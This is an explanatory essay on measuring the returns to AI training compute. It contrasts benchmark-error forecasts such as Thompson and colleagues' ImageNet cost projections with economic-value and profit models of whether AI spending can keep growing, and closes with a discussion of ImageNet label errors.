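# Benchmark error or economic value: measuring the returns to compute when forecasting whether AI spending can last

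## What a cost-limit forecast claims and where the output measure enters

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. A neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The learning takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, which is counted either in arithmetic operations or in the dollars they cost.

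From 2012 the compute behind the best-known systems grew far faster than chips improved, so developers got most of the growth by running more chips for longer. Between 2018 and 2022 several researchers made cost-limit forecasts, predicting that the rising cost of compute would soon make further AI progress unaffordable. In the best known of these, progress meant falling error on fixed tests, and each further cut in error took far more computing than the last. Whether such a curve can predict when AI spending will end is a separate question, because better test scores don't produce revenue by themselves.

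### Compute, training and inference

Developers spend compute on training, which builds the model, and on inference, which runs the finished model for users. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, describe training as a loop. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, works backward through the calculation to find how each parameter should change, adjusts the parameters a little, and repeats until the model is good enough or a preset number of rounds is over. A developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with every use.

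The compute used in a large training run is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated that an ordinary laptop would need about a year to do that much work. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At Google's advertised cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, that came to roughly $1.65 million. Because this figure assumes the chips ran at full speed throughout, Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

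Most of the forecasts start from the same figures, published in OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which circulated as "AI and Compute". According to the post, training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

### Benchmarks, error rates and diminishing returns

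A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. ImageNet, the most famous benchmark in image recognition, is a large collection of labeled photographs. A model has to name the object in each test picture, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Because the test stays the same, anyone can compare a model from 2012 with one from 2020.

When researchers plot error rate against compute, the points often fall near a power law, a curve on which multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies error by a fixed factor. The invented numbers below follow a power law in which every tenfold increase in training cost removes about a fifth of the remaining error.

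| Training cost | Error rate | Extra cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20.0% | – |
| $10 million | 15.9% | $2.2 million |
| $100 million | 12.6% | $28 million |
| $1 billion | 10.0% | $350 million |

Halving the error takes a thousand times as much money. The last column shows diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of compute adds less output than the one before. The same four points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, which is why it is tempting to extrapolate a power law.

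### The four steps

A full cost-limit forecast has this form:

1. Choose an output, the quantity that compute is supposed to buy.
2. Collect past models and fit a curve of that output against the compute each one used.
3. Extend the curve to some target that nobody has reached yet.
4. Convert the compute at that point into dollars.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, went through all four. For image recognition, they chose the ImageNet error rate as their measure, found that compute had grown with about the ninth power of the improvement, and extrapolated that reaching a 5% error rate would cost around $100 billion. Turning that price into a limit requires a stopping rule that states how much developers or investors would pay and for what. The forecasts mostly leave readers to judge whether the price is absurd.

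The other three steps depend on which output the forecaster chose. If the output is error rate, going from the $100 million model in the table to the $1 billion model looks like a bad purchase, because the extra $900 million lowers the error rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Now suppose the forecaster measures the same four models, with the same compute bill, by yearly revenue. Suppose also that customers have little use for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time, because they must check everything it does, but will hand over whole jobs to one that is wrong a tenth of the time. The four models might then earn $0.5 million, $8 million, $150 million and $3 billion a year. On those figures, the extra $900 million brings in an extra $2.85 billion every year, and the developer should look for the money to train a fifth model.

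Measuring value can also make a forecast more pessimistic. If customers are already content with 12.6% error, the billion-dollar model earns no extra revenue, and a forecast based on revenue predicts that spending will stop while the error rate is still falling. The choice of benchmark also matters when the measure is error. Thompson and colleagues estimated exponents from about 8 for question answering to around 50 for object detection, so the same method gives very different costs depending on the test.

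### The forecasts and what each one measured

Only some of the well-known forecasts include a measure of output. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, compared the growing cost of the largest experiments with the largest budgets he could imagine. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and that, allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the ceiling for a government at 1% of US GDP, about $200 billion, which is roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 4.3 tenfold steps, so the trend could continue for 5 to 6 years. With a ceiling of $20 billion for a private company, it could continue for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the government case to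 about 10 years.

Jérôme Pesenti, who then ran Facebook's AI work, made the same comparison on stage in July 2019. Speaking of the most compute that companies like Facebook and Google could afford for one experiment, he said "we are reaching that already", according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). He said more compute was still bringing gains, but he was worried about the budget.

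Thompson and colleagues measured an output, error on benchmarks, in the 2020 paper and again in a magazine version, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021). Lohn and Musser returned to budgets. They extended OpenAI's trend line from a model that would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. On that trend, the cost of a model would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, in October 2022, the Apollo programme's yearly expense in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the last date would slip only to November 2026. They also expected chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips to slow the trend, whatever anyone was willing to pay. Bartoldson and colleagues repeated the GDP comparison as one reason for their own work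 on cheaper training.

These budget comparisons skip the choice of output and fit compute against the calendar. Carey's and Lohn and Musser's dates would come out the same if the model at the end of the line were worth a trillion dollars a year or nothing. They also depend heavily on the growth rate that goes in. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems where OpenAI had used 15, and found a doubling about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. For the very largest models, a separate group that appeared in late 2015, it was about every 10 months. They thought that earlier analysts had drawn one line through both groups. Put the 10-month doubling into Carey's sum, with his other figures unchanged, and the $200 billion experiment moves from 5 or 6 years away to somewhere between 15 and 39. (The 10-month figure rests on only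 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues allowed that the apparent slowdown might be noise.)

All these people also made a narrower claim than "AI progress will stop". Carey, Pesenti, and Lohn and Musser forecast the end of growth of about tenfold a year. Pesenti expected companies to keep increasing their use of compute, but more slowly. Lohn and Musser expected progress to come increasingly from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues expected researchers either to find much more efficient methods or to see performance stagnate, rather than ever spend the sums in their projections. Slower growth can still increase spending greatly. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the growth in frontier companies' compute investment at about threefold a year, which multiplies spending 243 times in five years.

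### Two answers to what compute buys

The returns to compute can be measured by the fall in error on a fixed test, or by the value of the work the models do and what customers pay for it. Early forecasts already mentioned economic value, usually as a concession. In its 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that "sufficient economic incentive" could sustain it for several more years, noting that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Carey wrote that his trend could outlast a decade only if some extremely powerful AI technology brought massive economic gains, which would justify continued investment.

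Measuring output by economic value changes how the cost limit works, because the budget is no longer fixed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a cycle in which investment pays for better computing infrastructure, which yields more capable systems, which attract more users and further investment. If that is right, comparing next year's training cost with this year's research budget leaves out the main thing that changes the budget.

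*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two relationships in this cycle that people tend to conflate. The first is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and the second is how much GDP, or additional budget for AI firms, a given gain in capability brings. The second is less well established. The paper finds little direct evidence for the effect on GDP, and AI's measured contribution remains small relative to its measured capabilities. Budgets can grow through fundraising as well as revenue, so for a while investors' expectations can substitute for customers' spending. Forecasters who use value as the output measure have to estimate the second relationship, which those who use error rates don't need to do.

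A pessimist can also reason from output without choosing either measure. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a short post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, then the progress they had seen had taken more compute than they thought, so they had been overestimating the returns. This reasoning holds for any measure of output. How worrying the conclusion is depends on what the progress was worth, and Garfinkel did not specify what counts as a "capable" system.

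In 2020, error was a practical measure of output. Machine learning researchers routinely published error rates, which were free to collect and comparable across laboratories and years. Accuracy was so much the normal yardstick that *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) had to argue for reporting efficiency alongside it and for stating the "price tag" of a model. Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers and began with image classification because it had the most data and the longest history. Even so, many of the papers gave no details of the compute they had used, and the team had to drop speech recognition and two smaller image benchmarks for that reason. With so little published about what went into training a model, researchers had no hope of finding out what it earned.

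The large general models had hardly any revenue. As late as January 2022, the CSET report said that OpenAI had apparently turned from training a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for "financially viable products", such as Codex, a program that writes code. Older kinds of AI were already earning money. According to VentureBeat's account of Pesenti's talk, AI already chose the ads and recommendations that Facebook's users saw, and OpenAI estimated in 2018 that most neural-network compute went to inference, which suggests a good deal of practical use. But those earnings were part of advertising income, and no outsider could trace them to a training run.

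Thompson and colleagues found one company that had judged a model by its economic value. A large European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system that markedly improved its predictions of what customers would buy, because its executives thought the cost of training and running it was too high. The 2021 article gives no figures for the cost or the gain.

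## Stating when compute spending would stop

The supermarket executives' rule was to stop unless the system brought in more than it cost to train and run. A forecaster also has to specify who would refuse to pay, and why. Compute spending could stop growing for four reasons, and each needs its own evidence.

| Spending stops when | What the forecaster has to measure |
|---|---|
| The next dollar earns less than it costs | The extra profit that extra compute brings over the life of a model |
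| Investors will not finance the gap between income and spending | Expected revenue, when it will arrive, and how much cash the company can raise until then |
| Physical supply runs out | Production of chips, electricity, data centers and training data |
| Society judges the cost too high | Benefits and harms to everyone, including people who never deal with the developer |

### Finance, supply and society

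A company can make money on every model and still run out of cash, because it pays for the next model before that model earns anything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, illustrated this with invented numbers on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it has made $2 billion overall. But the company also spends $10 billion this year training the successor, which leaves it $7 billion short for the year.

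Whether investors cover the $7 billion depends on how much they expect the successor to earn, and when. Data centers take a year or two to build, so developers order compute based on a revenue forecast. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. On that trend, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought enough compute to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue, but that he would not buy that much compute. Forecasting this kind of stop requires dated revenue projections and an estimate of how wrong they could be, while error rates matter only through how investors interpret them.

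A supply limit on compute spending can be estimated without measuring what the compute produces. Amodei roughly estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, and that this was growing about threefold a year. At that rate it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year at his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. He doesn't expect the tripling to go on indefinitely. He thinks the economy might grow 10% or 20% a year with AI, so compute would eventually make up most of its output. Long before that, shortages would probably raise the prices of chips and power, making the next dollar of compute less profitable.

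Whether the cost is too high for society is a separate calculation. In their magazine article, Thompson and colleagues estimated that training an image-recognition model with a 5% error rate would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The 2020 paper called such costs prohibitive but did not weigh them against any benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits. If AI helped cure diseases, to use Amodei's example, patients would gain a great deal that neither the drug companies nor the AI developer could collect as revenue. The developer's accounts also leave out the harm from the emissions. A training run's profit or loss therefore does not show whether it is good for society.

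### When the next dollar stops paying

The profit condition is the one that a short formula can describe. Start with the power law from the image-recognition forecast, where E is the error rate, C is the money spent on training compute, and k and α are constants fitted to past models:

E = k·C^(−α)

Now suppose that value follows a power law in error. V is what the developer earns from the model over its lifetime, after paying to run it:

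V = A·E^(−γ)

A stands for the size of the market, and γ for how strongly value responds when error falls. If γ is 1, halving the error doubles the value. If γ is 3, halving the error multiplies the value by eight. Putting the first formula into the second gives value as a function of spending:

V = B·C^β, where B = A·k^(−γ) and β = αγ

Profit is V − C. It peaks where one more dollar of compute brings in exactly one more dollar, which happens when β·B·C^(β−1) = 1. Multiply both sides by C, and the condition becomes:

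C = βV

The best level of spending is a fixed share of value. With a β of 0.1, the developer should spend ten cents on training for every dollar the model earns. At that point the average dollar of compute has returned ten dollars, but the last dollar has returned only one. A high average return is therefore weak evidence that more spending would be profitable.

Amodei reached a similar result in words. He said that because returns are roughly logarithmic, a developer ends up putting a middling fraction of its compute into training, which is half in his example. Raising that to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times larger, and the money might be better spent on inference or engineers.

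All this holds only if β is below 1, that is, if returns diminish. If β is above 1, each dollar earns more than the one before, profit has no peak, and spending grows until finance, supply or society stops it.

If β is below 1, spending has a limit at C = (βB)^(1/(1−β)). This limit changes proportionally more than B does, so if β is 0.5, doubling B quadruples it. New uses raise B by making a given error rate worth more. Cheaper compute also raises B, because each dollar buys more operations. If β is 0.5 and the price of an operation halves, the limit doubles, and spending up to it buys four times as many operations.

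Competition can push B the other way. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models rival developers whose customers switch easily to a better product. If the best available models improve by 10% a year, a developer that doesn't improve its own loses nearly 30% of its economic value annually. The 30% figure comes from an assumed willingness to switch, not from company accounts. A model that loses value that fast has less time to repay its training cost.

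### One curve, three businesses

Thompson and colleagues fitted an α of 0.11 to the ImageNet results. On that curve, ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.11), or about 0.78, which removes about 22% of the errors. Suppose this improvement raises a company's revenue by 1%, and the extra compute raises its training bill from $10 million to $100 million.

| Yearly revenue | Extra revenue | Extra training cost | Result |
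|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $90 million | loses $89 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $90 million | gains $10 million |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $90 million | gains $1.91 billion |

All three companies face the same curve and the same costs. The break-even point is $9 billion in yearly revenue, which cannot be determined from ImageNet results.

If ten times the compute yields a 1% gain, β is only 0.0043. By the rule C = βV, the best training budget is about $430,000 for the smallest company, $43 million for the middle one and $880 million for the largest. The middle company is better off with the $100 million model than with the $10 million one, but it should have stopped at $43 million, because the last $57 million brought in less than it cost.

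These calculations treat all the new revenue as profit and count only one year of it. If serving customers costs half of that revenue, the break-even revenue doubles to $18 billion and the middle company loses $40 million. If the better model also keeps its advantage for two years, the break-even revenue falls back to $9 billion.

### Tasks with many steps

A 1% rise in revenue may be far too low where customers care about whole tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, errors occur independently, and the model never corrects them. With a 10% chance of error at each step, the model finishes the task 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%. With 5% it finishes 36% of the time, and with 1% it finishes 82%. The 82% system may be the only one worth paying for, even though each fall in the step error rate looks modest.

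If step error follows the ImageNet curve, halving it takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 545, times as much compute. A developer who spent $10 million to reach a 10% step error would have to spend about $5.45 billion to reach 5%. Reaching 1% would take more than a billion times the original compute and cost about $12 quadrillion.

If customers pay for each finished task, cutting the step error from 10% to 5% triples the value, which gives a γ of about 1.6 and a β of about 0.17. The developer gets three times the income for 545 times the cost, and profits from the improvement only if the 10% model was already earning about $2.8 billion. For β to reach 1 on this curve, γ has to be about 9, which means halving the error also multiplies the value by 545.

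Longer tasks have steeper value curves. At a 10% step error, γ reaches 9 when the task has about 82 steps, but a model with that error rate finishes such a task about once in 5,600 attempts. Value grows faster than the cost of compute only while the product rarely works and has little value.

The rule of stopping when the next dollar would earn back less than a dollar also fails when there is a threshold. If customers pay nothing until the model finishes four tasks in five, every dollar spent short of that point returns nothing, and a developer following the rule would never start. The developer has to compare the whole cost of reaching the threshold with everything it would earn afterward. On the ImageNet curve, no one could afford to reach it. Another route, such as better algorithms or a model that checks its work and repeats the steps it got wrong, could make the 82% system affordable.

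### Investing in spite of diminishing returns

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion internally, had fallen short of expectations, and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner quoted the story in an Econlib post about his doubts over the pace of progress. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has long followed AI scaling, replied in the comments that diminishing returns were not news, because developers had measured them in detail and used the curves to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. He argued there, and in his short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, that a result worse than the known power laws predict would be news.

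Branwen then listed what might have gone wrong with the new models. The training run might have failed, or the developer might have increased compute only tenfold, when earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold. The model might have learned to predict text less well than the curve implied, which would mean that α had shrunk. Or it might have predicted text as well as expected while benchmark scores stalled, or while users found it no more useful. The last possibility matters most for forecasting spending, because γ can fall even if the compute curve holds perfectly.

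Something like that may have happened since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. One withdrawal is weak evidence about economic value, since a company may also discontinue a large model because it is too expensive to run.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the amount of calculation a model requires, which determines its prediction loss (how badly it predicts text), from the energy and time the calculation takes. Each further cut in loss needs much more calculation, but better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better software reduce the energy and time. If a developer has the same physical resources every year, Lu's formula, with his example exponent of 0.063, implies that ten years of accumulated compute remove 14%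 of the loss that more compute can remove. If efficiency also doubles every two years, they remove 25%.

Lu cites two measured rates. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold over two years. He warns that these rates measure different things. The first works out to 0.75 doublings a year and the second to 4.1.

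Lu concludes that scaling can't continue without repeated efficiency gains. These gains aren't sufficient, because a developer could afford each new step and still have no reason to take it, and Lu's formulas don't include revenue.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) does consider financial returns. It reads OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law results as showing that halving the loss took a million times the compute, but it allows that financial returns might scale much better than loss. If those returns grow faster than spending, a few companies will each invest as much as they can, until they run short of power, chips or data.

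*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a pessimistic conclusion from similar numbers. It fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and finds that at the high-compute end, ten times the compute adds only 1 or 2 percentage points. The curve levels off near 95%. Scores on any test with a maximum must level off eventually, and the same 2 points would be worth very different amounts to the three companies above.

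### How much depends on γ

The optimists need γ to be large, but few say how large. In Forethought's example α is 0.05, so returns grow faster than spending only if γ is above 20, which means that halving the loss would have to multiply the value by more than a million.

In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If "intelligence" means something that rises with the logarithm of compute, then value that grows exponentially with intelligence follows the power law V = B·C^β, and super-exponential value means that β rises as spending grows. Hao and Merrill (2026) quote the passage in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* and point out that Altman has an interest in the claim and that it is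 not well defined.

Hao and Merrill built a fuller version of the profit calculation, for a firm that sells a language model's output and has no competitors. The firm chooses the size of the model, the amount of training data and how much output to sell. They found that if the price customers will pay rises in proportion to the model's quality, training spending could profitably grow by up to 7.6 times a year. If the price rises only with the logarithm of quality, which they took as a default while admitting a lot of uncertainty, the limit is 4.1 times. They put actual growth at fivefold, so current spending stays within the limit only if price rises nearly in proportion to quality. If hardware stopped improving, fivefold growth would be too fast even with fully proportional prices, because the limit would drop to 4.7 times.

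Two of the paper's conversions affect its verdict. The first compares ceilings in dollars with fivefold annual growth in operations. By the paper's own figure, a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending grew about 3.6-fold a year, which is under both ceilings. The second makes the ceilings too high. The paper takes an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and treats it as a threefold gain in quality. In the paper's formula, a threefold gain in quality is equivalent to a 39-fold saving in compute.

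A simpler check treats both gains as cheaper compute and uses C = βV. Each year, a dollar then buys about 4.1 times as much useful calculation as the year before (1.37 × 3), and the best budget grows by a factor of 4.1^(β/(1−β)), even if no one finds a new use for the models. The table uses the ImageNet value of α, 0.11, to calculate what each β requires of customers.

| β | γ needed | Value multiplies by, when error halves | Best yearly growth in spending |
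|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 23 | 4.1 times |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 82 | 27 times |

Returns diminish in every row, but the best budget keeps growing for as long as compute keeps getting cheaper. Its growth rate ranges from 1.2 to 27 times a year, depending only on the assumed γ. For cheaper compute alone to justify the actual growth of about 3.6 times a year, β has to be about 0.48. Hao and Merrill's most generous case amounts to a β of about 0.3. At that value, the market for a given quality of model would also have to grow by about 60% every year. These figures apply an exponent from image recognition to spending on language models, so they are useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

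Another argument suggests that β could exceed 1 without any extreme assumption about error. The research group Epoch AI notes that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Doubling inference compute therefore doubles output, while doubling training compute gives a better model that needs less inference for the same output. In Epoch's formula, output is proportional to I·T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1, though very uncertain. If c is 1, doubling both quadruples output. For a fixed total of compute, the formula gives the most output when T is c times I. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* likewise finds that the efficient split is a fixed ratio.

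Epoch's argument is about output and leaves out price effects. If four times the output brings in less than twice the revenue, because the extra output lowers the price, revenue still grows more slowly than spending and β is below 1. Epoch also expects the tradeoff between training and inference to hold only over a few factors of ten. Beyond some amount of training, a model gets no better at a given task, and more compute only adds copies. Revenue from that task then grows more slowly than spending if the extra copies lower the price at all.

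## Benchmark error as the output measure

The worked examples above use an exponent of 0.11, which comes from a single fit to a single image test. How much forecasters can rely on it depends on how Thompson and colleagues estimated it, and on whether a lower error rate is what AI developers are paying for.

### How Thompson and colleagues fitted the curve

Their paper starts with a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to reduce error. In most statistical problems, the typical error falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. Deep networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least sixteen times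 the compute. If performance is defined as one divided by the error rate, as they define it, compute has to grow with at least the fourth power of performance.

A simulation in the paper illustrates how more flexible models need more data. Only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables affected the outcome. A model that used only those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy. A model that used all 1,000 needed 1,500, and one that also penalized superfluous variables, which is closer to how deep learning behaves, needed 175.

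To see how real systems compared with this minimum, they used their 1,058 papers, which covered five kinds of task, each with a standard test:

- ImageNet: naming the object in a photograph
- MS COCO: finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around it
- SQuAD 1.1: answering questions about a short passage of text
- CoNLL 2003: picking out the names of people, places and organizations in news stories
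- WMT 2014: translating, mainly from English to French

Most papers gave few details about compute, so the study used two measures of it. Compute per network pass is the number of operations the network performs to process one input. It follows from the network's design but leaves out the number of passes in training. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the hours they ran. It covers the whole training run but also counts time when the chips were working inefficiently.

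### From the ninth power to $100 billion

The ninth-power estimate for ImageNet measures compute per network pass, and its 95% confidence interval runs from the 7th power to the 13.9th. Compute explained 43% of the variation in performance. Adding the calendar year to the regression explained another 12%, and three years of better methods improved performance about as much as ten times the compute. A separate fit to the best models at each level of compute gave an 11th power. Using hardware burden as the measure of compute gave about a 14th power.

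The best system in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5% and an estimated training cost of roughly $1 million. Reaching 5% means cutting the error rate by a factor of 11.5/5, or 2.3. The projected cost of training such a system depends on the power to which a forecaster raises that 2.3.

| Exponent | Source of the exponent | Compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Low end of the interval | 340 times | $340 million |
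| 9 | Compute per network pass | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 11 | Best models only | 9,500 times | $9.5 billion |
| 14 | Hardware burden | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The paper's projection of 100,000 times the compute at a cost of $100 billion matches the last row. Using that row is defensible because hardware burden is closer to what a developer pays for. But the 2021 magazine article gives the ninth power and the $100 billion within a few paragraphs of each other, and the ninth power leads to a price about a fiftieth as high.

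The shape of the curve matters even more than the exponent. Thompson and colleagues also tried a formula in which compute grows exponentially as error falls. It fitted past data roughly as well as the power law, but it put the cost of reaching 5% error at $10 quintillion, about 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output. They reported both estimates, which differ by a factor of 100 million. Past data therefore can't establish what reaching 5% error would cost.

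### What the authors concluded

Thompson and colleagues offered the factor of 100,000 as a measure of how much more efficient chips and algorithms would have to become, not as a forecast of spending. The efficiency techniques they surveyed fell far short of that. Of two recent methods for shrinking networks, one cut compute by a factor of 2 and the other by a factor of 8.

Their own time trend is more encouraging. If better methods kept providing gains equivalent to ten times the compute every three years, the total gain over 15 years would equal a 100,000-fold increase in compute, with no increase in spending. They doubted that they could count on this, since the gains might apply mainly to models behind the cutting edge, or might themselves require more compute.

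In the magazine article, they added that researchers who found no cheaper methods would "abandon working on these problems". AIhub (2021), introducing a panel discussion of the article, summarized it as saying that further cuts in error would be unsustainably expensive. That summary is fair but omits the condition that methods stay the same.

Besides the supermarket chain, the article reported two cases in which cost had already changed a leading laboratory's plans. When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system to play the video game StarCraft II, it chose not to try alternative designs for one important component because training them would have cost too much. OpenAI made a mistake in implementing GPT-3 but didn't fix it, explaining that the cost of retraining made it infeasible.

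In both cases, the developer skipped an extra training run because of its cost but went ahead with the project. Developers do this when another run isn't worth its price, and it is weak evidence about whether the field is near a limit. The supermarket chain did cancel its project, but a forecaster looking only at the error rate would have expected it to keep the system.

### The 2022 revision

Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in July 2022 to cover 1,527 papers and more kinds of task, including speech recognition and face detection. They also changed the first compute measure to cover all the operations in training instead of a single pass. The ImageNet exponent rose to about 12 (interval 10.6 to 14.1), and compute explained 71% of the variation. Halving the error would take more than 5,000 times the compute, up from about 500.

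Yet the projected cost of reaching 5% error fell from $100 billion to about $1 billion. The best models had reached 9% by then, and the exponent for hardware burden had fallen to 10.8, so going from 9% to 5% would take only 567 times as much compute. The projected costs for the other tests changed much more. The table gives costs to the nearest power of ten, as the paper does.

| Test | Target error | Starting error, 2020 | Projected cost, 2020 | Starting error, 2022 | Projected cost, 2022 |
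|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5% | 11.5% | $100 billion | 9.0% | $1 billion |
| MS COCO | 30% | 46.7% | $10^15 | 38.7% | $1 million |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% | 4.6% | $10 million | 9.4% | $1 trillion |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2% | 6.5% | $10^35 | 5.4% | $10^22 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 30% | 54.4% | $10^15 | 53.6% | no estimate |

The MS COCO row is the best test of the 2020 method because two years of progress followed it. With an exponent of around 50, cutting error from 46.7% to 38.7% should have taken about 12,000 times the compute, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The revision puts the cost of reaching 38.7% at about $100,000. Adding the newer models to the data lowered the exponent from about 50 to 16 and cut the estimated cost of reaching the 30% target by a factor of a billion.

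The SQuAD price instead rose 100,000-fold, largely because the two versions scored the test differently. In the revision, an answer is right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. By that rule, the best system got 9.4% wrong, about twice the error rate recorded in the first version two years earlier.

The revision had usable compute figures for only 12 models on CoNLL. The 95% interval for the exponent ran from 20 to 200, so reaching the 2% error target could take anywhere from 600 million to 10^86 times as much compute. The revision described this result as preliminary.

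Some researchers had measured scaling by training one design at several sizes, and a few had found much better returns. For an image-recognition design called NASNet, compute grew with only about the 5th power of performance. The revision argues that such studies mostly measure how badly a design performs when shrunk. If NASNet's trend held at larger sizes, a version with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would reach 6.85% error, more than two points better than the record at the time. Nobody had produced such a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if someone had tried to build one and failed.

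### Errors in the answer key

All of these projections treat a model's score as a measure of how often it is wrong. A month before the first version of the paper came out, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reported in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that this was no longer quite true of ImageNet. They used a range of models to propose labels for each test picture, and five human raters judged the proposals wherever the models and the old label disagreed. About 29% of the relabeled pictures either showed several objects or fell into a category with a duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but the original test accepts only one answer for each picture.

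Measured against the new labels, the original labels were right 90.0% of the time and Noisy Student, the best single model tested, was right 90.6% of the time, so the model identified what was in the pictures slightly more accurately than the original labels did.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for outright labeling mistakes. Their software flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 labels as suspicious, and five crowd workers checked each one. In 2,916 cases, or 6% of the test set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the label. This is a lower bound, since nobody checked the labels the software didn't flag. Across ten widely used datasets, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

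The most thorough check is recent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators and relabeled the whole test, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. In 3.8% of the pictures, there was no object from any of the 1,000 categories. (The annotators were not experts on snakes or dogs, and they could see models' suggestions, so some of the new labels will be wrong too.)

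If the 12% figure is right, a model that always named an object in the picture would have an error rate of at least 12% on the original test. The best models have error rates well below that, so they must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. To reach the 5% target, even a model that made no errors on the correctly labeled pictures would have to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels.

Models can learn to match a benchmark's official labels even when those labels are arbitrary or wrong, because labelers choose in consistent ways and the training pictures were labeled by the same process. A photograph of a desktop computer, for example, usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official answer in that category 30% of the time. Two of the leading models matched it 71%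 of the time. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse than the smaller ones on the same pictures once the labels were corrected. Some of the compute at the high end of the curve therefore went into predicting the labelers' choices.

Beyer and colleagues found that each point gained on the old labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among earlier models, but only 0.51 among later models. The official scores therefore overstated how much compute was improving the models' ability to recognize what the pictures show.

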